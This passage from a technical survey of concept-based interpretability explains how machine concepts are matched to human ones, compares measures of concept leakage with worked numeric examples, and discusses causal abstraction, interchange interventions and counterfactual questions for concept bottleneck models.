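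*Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) uses ordinary labelled examples instead of these changes. It assumes that each machine concept already corresponds to one unknown human concept, possibly on a different scale. The method fits a regression that predicts each human concept from all the machine concepts, with a penalty that pushes the weights of irrelevant ones towards zero. It then chooses the one-to-one matching with the greatest total weight.

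This provably finds the correct matching with high probability, given enough examples. Suppose that all the relationships are linear, that the machine concepts are uncorrelated in the sample, and that the errors are one-tenth as large as the variation to be explained. Then about 130 examples are enough to guarantee a correct matching with 95% probability for ten concepts, and about 180 for a hundred. The required number of examples grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of concepts.

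The guarantee requires the machine concepts to be only weakly correlated. In the linear case, the correlation between any two must be below 1/14, or about 0.07. A set of photographs containing only red sports cars and blue vans violates this condition because colour and body type are perfectly correlated. A machine concept that tracks colour and one that tracks body type would therefore match the label "red" equally well.

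## Measuring concept leakage

A machine concept that fails condition D1 often shows concept leakage. Leakage is hard to measure because properties in the world are correlated, so even a perfect concept contains some information about other properties.

Suppose that shape and colour each have two equally common values, 0 and 1, and that they agree in 90% of images. Three models each have a variable labelled "shape". The first variable equals the shape, the second equals the colour, and the third is a blend, shape + 0.2 × colour. When rounded to the nearest whole number, they match the true shape in 100%, 90% and 100% of images, respectively. Before rounding, they carry 0.531, 1 and 1 bits of information about colour.

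The 0.531 bits come from the correlation between shape and colour, not from leakage. Anyone who knows an object's shape can guess its colour with 90% accuracy, so a variable that represents shape should allow the same guess. A measure of leakage has to correct for this, either by using an intervention to break the correlation or by subtracting the information that the true concept gives about colour.

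### Leakage after an intervention

Marconato and colleagues break the correlation. Their measure, Λ, requires four steps:

1. Train the concept encoder and freeze it.
2. Choose a label Y that depends only on factors other than the ones the concepts are named after. For a model whose only concept is "shape", Y could be the colour.
3. Set those other factors by world intervention, so that they no longer vary with the named ones.
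4. Find the best predictor of Y that uses the machine concepts and the best predictor that ignores them.

Each predictor assigns a probability to every possible label. Its score is its log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. Λ is the difference between the two best scores:

Λ = max E[log q(Y | X)] − max E[log r(Y)]

Here q predicts the label of image X from its machine concepts alone, and r makes the same prediction for every image. With base-2 logarithms, Λ is in bits.

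If Y is the colour and both colours are equally common, the best r gives each colour a probability of 1/2 and scores −1. A predictor that sees the colour variable or the blend can give the correct colour a probability of 1, which scores 0, so Λ is 1 bit for both. Once the colours are randomised, true shape doesn't help predict them, so its Λ is 0.

The tester can draw the new values in step 3 from any distribution in which Y varies, but the choice affects Λ. If 99% of the objects get the same colour, even the colour variable has a Λ of only 0.08 bits, because there is little to predict. Two values of Λ are therefore comparable only if the tests used the same label and the same distribution.

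### The two bounds

Marconato and colleagues prove that

I(M, Y) ≤ Λ ≤ I(G, Y)

where M stands for the machine concepts shown to the user and G for the other factors, after the intervention. The upper bound holds because the image is related to Y only through G, so nothing computed from the image can predict Y better than G does.

The lower bound is the information that the machine concepts carry about the label. It equals Λ if the encoder always gives the same output for the same image, but Λ can be larger if the encoder is noisy. Suppose a variable encodes the colour but is wrong at random one time in ten. A single output carries 0.53 bits about colour. But Λ averages the predictions over all the outputs the encoder might give for an image. This average always gives the correct colour a probability of 0.9, which scores −0.15, so Λ is 0.85 bits.

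We can use the lower bound to express earlier results in bits. The ordinary bottleneck's 80% leakage in the *GlanceNets* position experiment corresponds to 90% accuracy. If both corners were equally common, Λ was at least 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. The GlanceNet without rejection allowed 99% accuracy, so under the same assumption its Λ was at least 0.92 bits.

### Why separation gives zero

A representation has content-style separation if, when the named factors (the content) are fixed, changing any of the others (the style) doesn't change the machine concepts. This means that EMPIDA, the measure of interference introduced with D1, is zero for the two groups of factors.

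Under this condition, the machine concepts depend only on the named factors and on independent noise. The intervention makes the named factors independent of the other factors, and the label depends only on those other factors. The machine concepts therefore carry no information about the label, and Λ is zero.

Aligned concepts always have this property, so they cannot leak. But concepts can have it without being aligned, as Marconato and colleagues note. For example, a model might mix shape and size in both of its concepts but ignore position. It would leak nothing about position, yet a user couldn't say which concept was "shape".

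They also prove a version for labels that depend on one of the named concepts. If a model has aligned concepts for fur, tails and a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, only the concept for that feature can help tell the animals apart. If "fur" also helps, the concepts are not aligned.

### What a value of zero does not prove

Marconato and colleagues also argue in their September 2023 preprint that leakage can be zero only if the machine concepts contain no information about the other factors. They base this on the data-processing inequality, the rule that processing a signal cannot add information to it. From this rule they infer that

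I(M, Y) ≥ I(M, G)

But the rule gives the reverse, I(M, Y) ≤ I(M, G). The machine concepts M are related to the label Y only through G, so they carry at most as much information about Y as about G.

For a counterexample, let G be two independent fair bits, the first for whether a shape is on the left or right of the image and the second for whether it is at the top or bottom. The label Y is the first bit, and the variable named "shape" is the second. The variable doesn't help predict Y, so Λ is zero, even though the variable carries one bit of information about G. The journal version, which appeared that November, repeats the mistake. The proofs of the two bounds and of the result about separation don't depend on it, so they still hold.

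A Λ of zero rules out leakage only for the label used in the test. A label with a different value for each combination of the other factors, such as one value for each of the four corners of the image, would have revealed the missing bit.

Marconato and colleagues suggest using leakage as a proxy for content-style separation. A positive Λ shows that separation has failed, but a Λ of zero doesn't show that it holds. Suppose a variable equals 1 when shape and colour differ and 0 when they agree. Once the colours are randomised, the variable alone gives no information about colour, so Λ is zero. But changing the colour while keeping the shape fixed always changes the variable, so separation fails. EMPIDA would detect this failure, as would measuring the variable's accuracy for shape, which is 50% when the colours are random.

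### Subtracting what the true concept reveals

Researchers often cannot set the other factors. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) leave the correlations in place, use the annotations as a baseline, and define two kinds of leakage.

Concepts-task leakage, or CTL, is extra information about the label that the model was trained to predict. They give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy images, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, and the model may learn to store this in its value for "tumour grade". A doctor who corrects the grade would then also erase what the model had stored about the spread. For a machine concept M with annotation A, the score is

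CTL = max(0, (I(M, Y) − I(A, Y)) / H(Y))

where H is entropy. Dividing by H(Y) keeps the score between 0 and 1. If M is less informative than its annotation, the score is zero, because the model has learned the concept badly but has not leaked.

Interconcept leakage, or ICL, is extra information that one machine concept carries about another:

ICL = max(0, I(M₁, M₂) / √(H(M₁) H(M₂)) − I(A₁, A₂) / √(H(A₁) H(A₂)))

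Parisini and colleagues average the first score over all concepts and the second over all pairs. They conclude that one model leaks more than another if both of its scores are clearly higher, or if one is higher and the other is about the same. If one score is higher and the other is lower, they draw no conclusion.

Suppose the label is the colour. CTL is 0 for the true shape, and 1 − 0.531 = 0.469 for both the colour variable and the blend. Now suppose each model also has a second concept, "colour", which it predicts perfectly. ICL is again 0 for the true shape and 0.469 for the colour variable, but only 0.29 for the blend. The blend has four possible values, so its entropy is higher and the formula divides by a larger number.

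Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, treat the annotations as already known instead of subtracting their information. Their measure is the reduction in uncertainty about the label when someone who knows all the annotations A also learns the machine concepts:

I(Y; M | A) = H(Y | A) − H(Y | M, A)

With colour as the label and shape as the only annotation, this gives 0, 0.469 and 0.469 bits for the three variables, the same as CTL. The two measures can disagree. Suppose shape and colour are independent and the label is their sum, which can be 0, 1 or 2. Either property alone gives half a bit of information about the sum. If the variable named "shape" is really the colour, CTL is zero, because colour is as informative as shape. But knowing the true shape leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the sum, and the variable removes all of it, so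 Makonnen and colleagues' measure is 1 bit.

If the model also has a "colour" variable that actually encodes the shape, all three scores are zero. The annotations now include both properties and determine the sum, so the machine concepts add no information about it. Concept accuracy would reveal the swap, since each variable would match its own annotations only half the time. Leakage scores therefore supplement concept accuracy but can't replace it.

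### Estimating information with classifiers

When there are only a few possible values, we can calculate these quantities by counting. A real model's outputs are continuous and may number in the hundreds, so researchers have to estimate the information.

Makonnen and colleagues train two classifiers to predict the label, one from the annotations alone and the other from the annotations and the machine concepts. They estimate leakage as the difference between the classifiers' average losses. If the first has a loss of 0.9 bits and the second 0.6, the estimate is 0.3 bits. An overconfident classifier would distort the result, so they first rescale the predicted probabilities to match how often the classifier is right.

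The researchers tested this on artificial data with 500 or 2,500 features. Some features determined the true concepts. The rest influenced the label and leaked into the "predicted" concepts, which they constructed by formula. Over 30 steps, the researchers moved features from the second group to the first, which should reduce leakage.

The estimates fell in nearly all settings, but how steadily they fell depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable. A small neural network did well when there was little noise. Random forests often gave negative estimates, although true mutual information can't be negative. This can happen because the two classifiers are trained separately, and the one with more inputs may learn less well from a small sample.

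In a preliminary test on a trained concept bottleneck model, the estimate fell as the weight of the concept loss increased, as expected. These tests check only whether the estimate moves in the right direction. They don't compare it with a known number of bits, and all the data were synthetic.

### Impurity scores

An earlier paper, *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023), proposed two scores that measure how well machine concepts predict each other's annotations.

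For the oracle impurity score (OIS), one trains a small network for each pair of concepts to predict the annotation of one from the machine's value for the other. Its performance is measured by the AUC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These values form a table π(M, A), and a second table, π(A, A), contains the values for networks that receive the true annotations instead. For k concepts,

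OIS = (2/k) ‖π(M, A) − π(A, A)‖

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

In the example, a network can predict colour from the true shape with an AUC of 0.9, and from the colour variable or the blend with an AUC of 1, a difference of 0.1. If the variable named "shape" were pure noise, the AUC would be 0.5 and the difference −0.4. Squaring removes the sign, so this pair would add more to the OIS than a real leak does. A high OIS can therefore mean that a concept reveals too little.

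The niche impurity score (NIS) measures information spread over several variables. Suppose one machine concept is a random bit, and another equals that bit if the colour is 0 and its opposite if the colour is 1. Together they determine the colour, but neither alone reveals it, so a score based on pairs of variables will not detect the leak. To compute the NIS, one removes the machine concepts most closely related to a given annotation, called its niche, and tries to predict the annotation from the rest. The NIS is the average result over all the concepts and over different thresholds for belonging to the niche. According to *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, 0.5 means no impurity and 1 means that information about the concepts is dispersed over many variables.

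Raman and colleagues computed both impurity scores, OIS and NIS, for networks of different depths, trained on synthetic images of two shapes. Neither score indicated impurity in any of the networks, although the locality tests had separated the networks clearly. The scores only compare predictions with annotations on existing images, so they can't show which part of an image a prediction depends on.

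### How the scores compare on benchmarks

Parisini and colleagues compared CTL and ICL with the OIS. They estimated mutual information from the distances between neighbouring data points. For each point, they measured the distance to its nearest neighbours using both variables together, then counted the points within that distance on each variable alone. The fewer such points there are, the more strongly the variables depend on each other.

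To check the scores against an independent sign of leakage, they used concept correction. They replaced all of a model's concepts with the true values and measured how far its accuracy fell below that of a label predictor trained on the true values from the start. A large shortfall means that the model's label predictor relies on something in the concepts that isn't in the annotations. Two models trained on a small artificial dataset, TabularToy, both had a concept accuracy above 99% and a label accuracy of about 99%. The one that passed probabilities to its label predictor had no shortfall, while the one that passed unbounded scores had a shortfall of 30 percentage points.

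The table shows the correlation between each leakage score and this shortfall across models, where 1 is perfect. HAM10K contains images of skin lesions annotated with 18 concepts, and the models predict whether each lesion is malignant.

| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, weakly related concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| TabularToy, strongly related concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
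| dSprites, weakly related concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, strongly related concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, weakly related concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, strongly related concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| HAM10K | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL had a higher correlation than the OIS on all eight datasets. ICL did on only five, although Parisini and colleagues say that both of their scores systematically did better. The comparison also favours CTL, because the shortfall is a loss of label accuracy and the OIS was not meant to measure information about the label.

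In another test, they used "hard" bottleneck models, which round each concept to 0 or 1 and train the label predictor on the true concepts. CTL and ICL were close to zero for these models. The OIS was about as high as for models with a lot of leakage, and it varied widely when the researchers recomputed it for the same model. The NIS was also very high, and it tended to be lower for models that leaked more. The researchers assumed that hard models do not leak. The label predictor could not have learned to use leaked information, because it was trained on the true concepts, but the learned concepts can still contain it. For example, the colour variable labelled "shape" is already 0 or 1, so rounding does not change it.

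Parisini and colleagues acknowledge that correction is an imperfect measure of leakage. They argue that a large shortfall is a sure sign of leakage, but that a model without one may still leak. Leakier concept embedding models can even respond better to correction. Such a model has two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects the vector for the true state. On two of the five datasets, the vectors for the true state carried more information about the label than the vectors for the false state, so correcting a concept could improve the prediction partly by supplying this extra information.

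CTL and ICL don't work for these vectors either, because estimates of mutual information are biased by an amount that depends on the number of dimensions. If you subtracted an estimate for a single number from one for a long vector, the difference would reflect both leakage and bias. The researchers instead compared the vectors of different models. Models whose vectors carried more information about the label had higher label accuracy, whatever their concept accuracy.

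### Soft values or mixed factors

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), by Marton Havasi, Sonali Parbhoo and Finale Doshi-Velez, gives a different explanation. As Marconato and colleagues summarise it, leakage can occur because a model represents a yes-or-no concept with a continuous value, which can carry more information than yes or no. For example, a model might use only the concepts "fur" and "tail" to distinguish cats from dogs. Both animals have fur and a tail, but a "fur" score of 0.93 could mean a cat and 0.97 a dog.

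According to Makonnen and colleagues, Havasi and colleagues proposed a remedy that makes the concepts hard, predicts them one after another so the model can learn their correlations, and adds a separate hard channel for any other information needed to predict the label.

Marconato and colleagues reply that a lack of content-style separation causes the leakage. If the score for "fur" depended only on fur, it would carry no information about the species, however precise it was.

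The evidence supports part of each view. Parisini and colleagues found that models passing unbounded scores to the label predictor leaked more than models passing probabilities, even when the concept loss had a high weight. This fits Havasi and colleagues' diagnosis. But Mahinpei and colleagues showed, using a hundred random concepts, that yes-or-no values can also reveal a lot about an image, and continuous values don't have to leak. Continuous values allow a model to encode extra information, and a failure of separation means that it has done so.

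Separation is harder to achieve when concept scores are probabilities. If a photograph is dark, a well-calibrated model should give a less certain score for "fur", so the score will depend on the lighting. This dependence is a failure of separation under Marconato and colleagues' definition, even though the score correctly reflects the model's uncertainty.

Leakage can also increase when the label predictor is too simple for the task or when concepts are missing. Parisini and colleagues trained models with a linear label predictor on tasks that no linear function of the true concepts could solve. Leakage increased in seven of nine comparisons, because the encoder distorted the concepts to compensate for what the label predictor couldn't compute. Leakage also increased in 14 of 15 comparisons when they removed some of the concepts needed for the task. Giving the concept loss more weight reduced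 leakage but never eliminated it, and with a weight above about 10 the models often failed to learn the task.

### Which measure detects which fault

The table applies the measures to the three variables labelled "shape", with colour as the label. "Randomised" means someone set each object's colour by tossing a coin.

| | Shape | Colour | Shape + 0.2 × colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for shape, as observed | 100% | 90% | 100% |
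| Accuracy for shape, colours randomised | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Bits about colour, as observed | 0.531 | 1 | 1 |
| Bits about colour beyond those in true shape | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Bits about colour, colours randomised (Λ) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bits about shape, colours randomised | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Factor that D1 matches to the variable | shape | colour | none |

On the original images, the colour variable's accuracy is slightly below perfect and the blend's is perfect. Randomising the colours reduces the colour variable's accuracy to chance, which reveals its fault, but the blend's fault doesn't show in its accuracy on either set of images. Both leakage measures detect that the two variables are faulty but can't tell them apart. Measuring how much information each variable has about shape would distinguish them, as would testing D1. The blend fails D1, while the colour variable passes it but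 matches the wrong factor.

The two cases need different repairs. Rounding the blend to 0 or 1 gives the true shape, but it doesn't fix the colour variable, which needs to be renamed or retrained.

Information measures also do not depend on how large a leak is in the variable's own units. If the blend were shape + 0.0002 × colour, it would still carry a full bit about colour, because a sufficiently precise predictor could recover colour from the fourth decimal place. EMPIDA, however, would fall to a thousandth of its previous value. A user who sees the blend rounded to two decimals would not notice this leak, but a label predictor with a large enough weight could still use it.

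The most serious weakness of the subtraction method is that it measures less leakage as the correlation gets stronger. If shape and colour agree in 99% of images instead of 90%, the true shape carries 0.92 bits about colour, and the measured leakage of the colour variable drops from 0.469 to 0.08 bits. If they always agree, as in the collections of red sports cars and blue vans, the measured leakage is zero. The variable is equally wrong in all three cases, and its Λ stays at 1 bit.

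An analyst who can't repaint the objects may be able to imitate the intervention by giving the four combinations of shape and colour equal weight, as long as all four appear in the data. This works if no other property of the images varies with shape or colour.

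## Concepts that cause one another: alignment and causal abstraction

Changing an object's colour doesn't change its shape, so the tests described so far could change one factor at a time. Many concepts are less independent. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a metal object whose temperature affects its colour. An iron bar turns from grey to red when heated from 20°C to 800°C. The effect goes only one way, because painting the bar red doesn't warm it.

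They argue that people treat this relation as part of what the words mean. A user would not call a machine concept "temperature" if the machine's concept of colour never changed with it as expected.

### How the effect reaches the machine

Suppose a model describes the bar with three machine concepts. M₁ is its temperature in Celsius, M₂ is 0 for grey and 1 for red, and M₃ is the temperature in Fahrenheit.

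| What someone does to a cold grey bar | M₁ | M₂ | M₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 0 | 68 |
| Heats it to 800°C | 800 | 1 | 1,472 |
| Paints it red | 20 | 1 | 68 |
| Coats it in heatproof grey paint, then heats it to 800°C | 800 | 0 | 1,472 |

These concepts are block-wise aligned, with M₁ and M₃ in the block for temperature and M₂ in the block for colour. Block-wise alignment allows one block of factors to cause changes in another. The model needs no rule connecting M₁ to M₂, because the effect happens in the metal. Heat changes the bar's colour, which changes the input, and the encoder then encodes the new colour.

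Marconato and colleagues' Proposition 4 makes two guarantees about block-wise aligned concepts:

- Setting a block of factors isolates the matching machine concepts from interventions on all other factors. In the last row, the paint fixes the colour, so heating the bar no longer affects M₂.
- Setting the block to different values gives the matching machine concepts different values on average.

Both guarantees follow from the definition. M₂ depends only on colour and independent noise, so nothing else can affect it once the colour is fixed. The second restates the requirement that the averages determine the factors.

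A user who only heats the bar cannot name M₂, because it might represent colour or it might be a crude thermometer that switches from 0 to 1 at 600°C. Painting the bar distinguishes the two, since paint changes a colour variable but not a thermometer. When one concept causes another, name transfer therefore requires interventions on the effect as well as on the cause. According to Marconato and colleagues, the transfer can succeed as long as the user does not change too many factors at once.

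### Two routes to one prediction

In name transfer, the user changes something in the world and watches the machine respond. Sometimes the user can't tell how a change would affect the input, and has to rely on a causal model of the machine's own concepts, which researchers might estimate from data. The user can then predict the result of heating the bar by two routes:

- Intervene, then translate. Set the temperature to 800°C in the person's causal model, work out the colour, and translate both values into machine concepts.
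- Translate, then intervene. Translate the intervention into M₁ = 800 and work out the consequences in the machine's causal model.

If both routes always lead to the same result, mathematicians say that the diagram of the two routes commutes. This agreement is the core idea of causal abstraction, a relation between two causal models that describe a system in different variables. Marconato and colleagues adapted it to human and machine concepts in 2023. They write β for the block-wise aligned map from human concepts H to machine concepts M. The machine's model is a β-aligned causal abstraction of the person's if every intervention on H satisfies

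β applied to p(H | do(H₁ = h)) = p(M | do(M₁ = m))

where m is the translation of h, and the same holds for interventions on any other set of human concepts.

They also give a counterexample in which alignment holds but this condition fails. M₁ is aligned with temperature and M₂ with colour, but the machine's causal model has no arrow from M₁ to M₂. Suppose half the bars in the data are hot and red and the other half are cold and grey. A model with no arrow could account for the correlation through a shared cause, such as the workshop where each bar was photographed. Another might wrongly have the arrow run from M₂ to M₁.

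| Prediction | Person's model | Machine's model, shared cause only | Machine's model, colour causes temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bars that are red after heating | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of bars that are red after cooling | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of bars that are hot after painting them red | 50% | 50% | 100% |

All three models fit the original data perfectly, so no amount of that data would show which one is right. Two of them make wrong predictions even though each machine concept has the correct name.

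An ordinary concept bottleneck model has the same gap because it predicts each concept separately from the image. If a user sets "temperature" to 800, "colour" stays grey, and the label predictor receives a combination that may never have occurred in training.

A causal abstraction does not guarantee alignment either. Marconato and colleagues note that the usual definitions allow a translation between the two models that no person could follow.

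### Swapping activations between two runs

Most research on causal abstraction in machine learning compares a neural network with an algorithm that it might be carrying out. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. Someone sees two pairs of objects and must say whether the relation within each pair is the same. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

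- B₁ is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if it doesn't.
- B₂ is the same for the second pair.

The answer is yes if B₁ = B₂.

In the simplest case, called constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm corresponds to its own group of neurons. The definition includes this grouping because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents a variable. For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ encode the first two objects, and two neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). The neurons have equal values only when the objects match, so together they represent B₁.

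An interchange intervention tests such a proposal with two inputs, called the base and the source. Suppose the first pair matches in the base but not in the source, and the second pair matches in the source but not in the base. The correct answer is no for both. The test has three steps:

1. Run the network on the source and record the activations that are supposed to represent B₁.
2. Run it on the base, but replace those activations with the recorded ones.
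3. Compare the output with the algorithm's answer after the same swap. B₁ is now 0 and B₂ is still 0, so the answer should be yes.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in separate neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons, n₁ = B₁ + B₂ and n₂ = B₁ − B₂. The base has B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0, so its activations are (1, 1). The source has the opposite values, so its activations are (1, −1). Swapping n₁ changes nothing, and swapping n₂ or both neurons changes B₁ and B₂ together. The answer stays no in every case. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

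z₁ = (n₁ + n₂)/√2 = √2 B₁

z₂ = (n₂ − n₁)/√2 = −√2 B₂

Swapping z₁ and rotating back gives activations of (0, 0), which mean that neither pair matches, and the answer changes to yes.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and others had proposed earlier, finds such a rotation automatically. It performs many swaps and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent, leaving the network unchanged, to make the network's outputs agree with the algorithm's as often as possible. Geiger and colleagues report that the earlier work could not match the algorithm to groups of neurons in a network trained on the pairs task, but that a rotation revealed the algorithm.

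In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) repeated this experiment. Each object was a list of four numbers. The network had three layers of 16 neurons each and was over 99% accurate. As in the original work, rotations gave much lower interchange accuracy in the third layer than in the earlier ones. A researcher might conclude that the network compares the pairs early and that B₁ and B₂ are no longer separate by the third layer.

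### When the translation does the work

That conclusion no longer held when Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a more flexible, non-linear map. Accuracy was then close to perfect in all three layers. With the most flexible map they tried, accuracy exceeded 80% in the first layer of an untrained network with random weights.

They also prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. The theorem covers interchange interventions and makes four further assumptions:

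- The possible inputs can be counted, as texts and digital images can.
- Each layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- In each layer, some pattern of activations produces each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm fit the order of the network's layers.

Roughly, the proof works because a swap usually creates a combination that no real input produces. A flexible map can identify both inputs from the activations, look up the answer the algorithm would give, and send the combination to activations that produce that answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

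Sutter and colleagues found the same thing with language models. In their task, a sentence introduces two people, then one of them gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was mentioned first or second. They tested models with 31 to 410 million parameters and reached 100% interchange accuracy with random weights at every size, although the two smallest models fail the task even after training. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect interchange accuracy at every stage. Linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained.

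These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The one exception was an algorithm for the pairs task that first copies the first object. It stayed at about 50% with every map, which the researchers attribute to the maps not being powerful enough.

One possible reply is that a genuine abstraction should generalise. The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. When they tested a learned map on sentences with names absent from its training data, its accuracy was low. But the maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, so a test that used only familiar names would have missed this failure.

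Another reply is to limit which maps are allowed. Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps, and argue that the choice of class should depend on what we want from a computational explanation. They say that, at the time of writing, no one had found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small networks can do so. Sutter and colleagues consider the evidence for non-linear representations strong and warn that a linear map would miss them.

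Even linear maps can mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine an English language model with an extra neuron that registers the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections. Suppose its value g is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman". Another direction, n, controls the verb. It is −1 for a singular subject, which produces "is", and 1 for a plural one, which produces "are". Now let the map treat the diagonal between g and n as a single variable, and swap its value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man:

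- The base has (g, n) = (−2, −1) and the source has (2, −1).
- Moving the base along the diagonal until it is level with the source adds 2 to both numbers, which gives (0, 1).
- Since n is now positive, the model writes "are".

The swap makes gender appear to control the verb, although the model never uses the gender neuron. A swap between two sentences about women would reveal the mistake in this example, because the verb would stay "is". That check fails when the proposed rule agrees with the model's normal outputs. The paper reports that DAS with linear maps found such parasite features in real language models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

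Geiger and colleagues take a criterion from the philosophy of representation. A variable represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the variable can misrepresent the property. The gender neuron fails this criterion because the model doesn't use the information the neuron carries.

The definition of alignment already limits the maps between human and machine concepts, through condition D2 for single concepts and the simulatability requirement for blocks. People presumably could not simulate an eight-layer neural network, but the definition does not settle the choice that Sutter and colleagues describe for simpler maps.

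### Which "what if" questions a model can answer

Causal abstraction concerns the general effects of interventions, but people often ask about a single case, such as whether a classifier would have given a particular face the same label if the person had not been smiling. Answering requires combining what the photograph shows with a change that didn't happen. Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025), in *From Black-box to Causal-box*, call a class of models causally interpretable for such a question if any two models in the class that fit the data identically give the same answer.

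They prove that models predicting directly from pixels never meet this condition, and that models using concepts may not either. In their example, a model uses three features to predict whether people will find a face attractive: gender, smiling and high cheekbones. Smiling raises the cheekbones. The model predicts "attractive" if the person is smiling or has high cheekbones. Given a photograph of a smiling man with high cheekbones, the question is what the model would have predicted if he had not smiled.

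The answer depends on whether his cheekbones would still have looked high. Compare two accounts of how smiling affects them:

- In the first, hidden factors decide separately how the cheekbones look with and without a smile. They look high in 60% of smiling faces and 30% of unsmiling ones, and seeing one smiling photograph of him reveals nothing about his face at rest. The probability of "attractive" is 0.3.
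- In the second, 60% of people have a bone structure that makes high cheekbones possible. These people show them whenever they smile and half the time when they don't. The photograph reveals that he has this bone structure, so the probability is 0.5.

Both accounts predict high cheekbones in 60% of people who smile and 30% of people who don't, so they fit the same data. An experiment that made randomly chosen people stop smiling would not distinguish the two accounts either, since both predict that 30% of those people would have high cheekbones.

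Hwang and colleagues prove a rule for avoiding this problem. A model can be used to answer a question about changing certain features if and only if every feature it uses is either being changed or not an effect of those being changed. The model in the example can be used for questions about changing gender or cheekbones, but not the smile. If it did not use cheekbones, it could be used for all three. For any list of questions, there is one largest set of features the model can use. Finding this set requires knowing only the effects of the features in the questions, not the whole causal graph.

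To answer a permitted question, one model estimates the features from the image and another predicts the label from them:

P(label if not smiling | image) = Σ P(label | not smiling, gender) × P(gender | image)

The sum is over the possible genders. Suppose the first model assigns a 90% probability to the face being a man's, and the second gives an unsmiling man a 20% chance of the label "attractive" and an unsmiling woman a 60% chance. The sum is then 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24.

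This calculation is a concept correction because it overwrites "smiling" and leaves the other features unchanged. The rule therefore implies that a concept correction gives the same answer as a world intervention when the intervention would change nothing else that the label predictor uses. For the iron bar, correcting a concept in a model that uses both temperature and colour gives the right answer to "what if it had been painted grey?" but generally not to "what if it had been cold?"

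The restriction can cost accuracy, because it removes features that help to predict the label. Hwang and colleagues tested this trade-off on images of coloured digits with a bar at the top, in which the digit affected the bar. They compared four models:

| Features used | Accuracy | Can answer "what if the digit were different?" |
|---|---|---|
| Digit, colour, bar | highest | no |
| Digit, bar | between the two | no |
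| Digit, colour | between the two | yes |
| Digit | lowest | yes |

The model with all three features made large errors on this question. All four models correctly answered questions about changing the colour, which affects neither of the other features. The researchers also applied the method to photographs of celebrities. A model using only smiling and gender predicted that a person would have looked more attractive with a smile, which matches common sense but can't be checked against a true answer.

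The rule assumes that each feature represents the concept it is named after. If the variable called "smiling" responds to bright lighting, the formula still gives a single answer, but that answer is about lighting rather than smiling.

### Bottlenecks with arrows

A designer can also keep colour and include the arrow, so that the model computes colour from temperature. De Felice and colleagues' causally reliable bottleneck connects its concepts in a causal graph this way. If a user sets the temperature to 800 in such a model, the colour changes too, and the two routes from the metal example can agree as long as the graph and its equations are correct.

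Their experiment with coloured digits gives some evidence that learned equations can be reliable even when the concept encoder isn't. The model was trained on biased data and learned the step from digit to parity correctly, but not the step from image to digit.

Hwang and colleagues object that methods of this kind often cannot guarantee consistent answers about individual cases. They cite causal concept graph models, which Gabriele Dominici and colleagues introduced in 2024. Both accounts of the smiling man's cheekbones, for example, have the same arrow from smiling to cheekbones. That arrow and correct probabilities are enough to predict what happens on average when people stop smiling, but not what would have happened to this man if he had not been smiling.

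When concepts cause one another, it also matters why a user changes a value. Suppose the encoder mistakes a red-hot bar for a grey one at 20°C, and the user corrects the colour to red. The correction gives information about the bar without changing it, so the temperature estimate should rise too. De Felice and colleagues treat such a correction as a do-intervention, which removes the arrow from temperature to colour and leaves the temperature estimate at 20°C.

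## When data and labels determine a concept's meaning

Hwang and colleagues' two accounts of the smiling man's cheekbones fit the same photographs but lead to different answers to a question about him. A model's concepts can be underdetermined in the same way. Several ways of assigning meanings to its variables may fit the training data equally well, and only one may match what the user means by the words.

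A concept is identifiable if the data and some stated assumptions rule out every alternative except harmless changes, such as listing the concepts in a different order. Locatello and colleagues used rotated factors to show that images alone are not enough to identify concepts. Researchers have since studied two additions that can be enough: datasets that a person has filtered by concept, and labels for a task that depends on the concepts.

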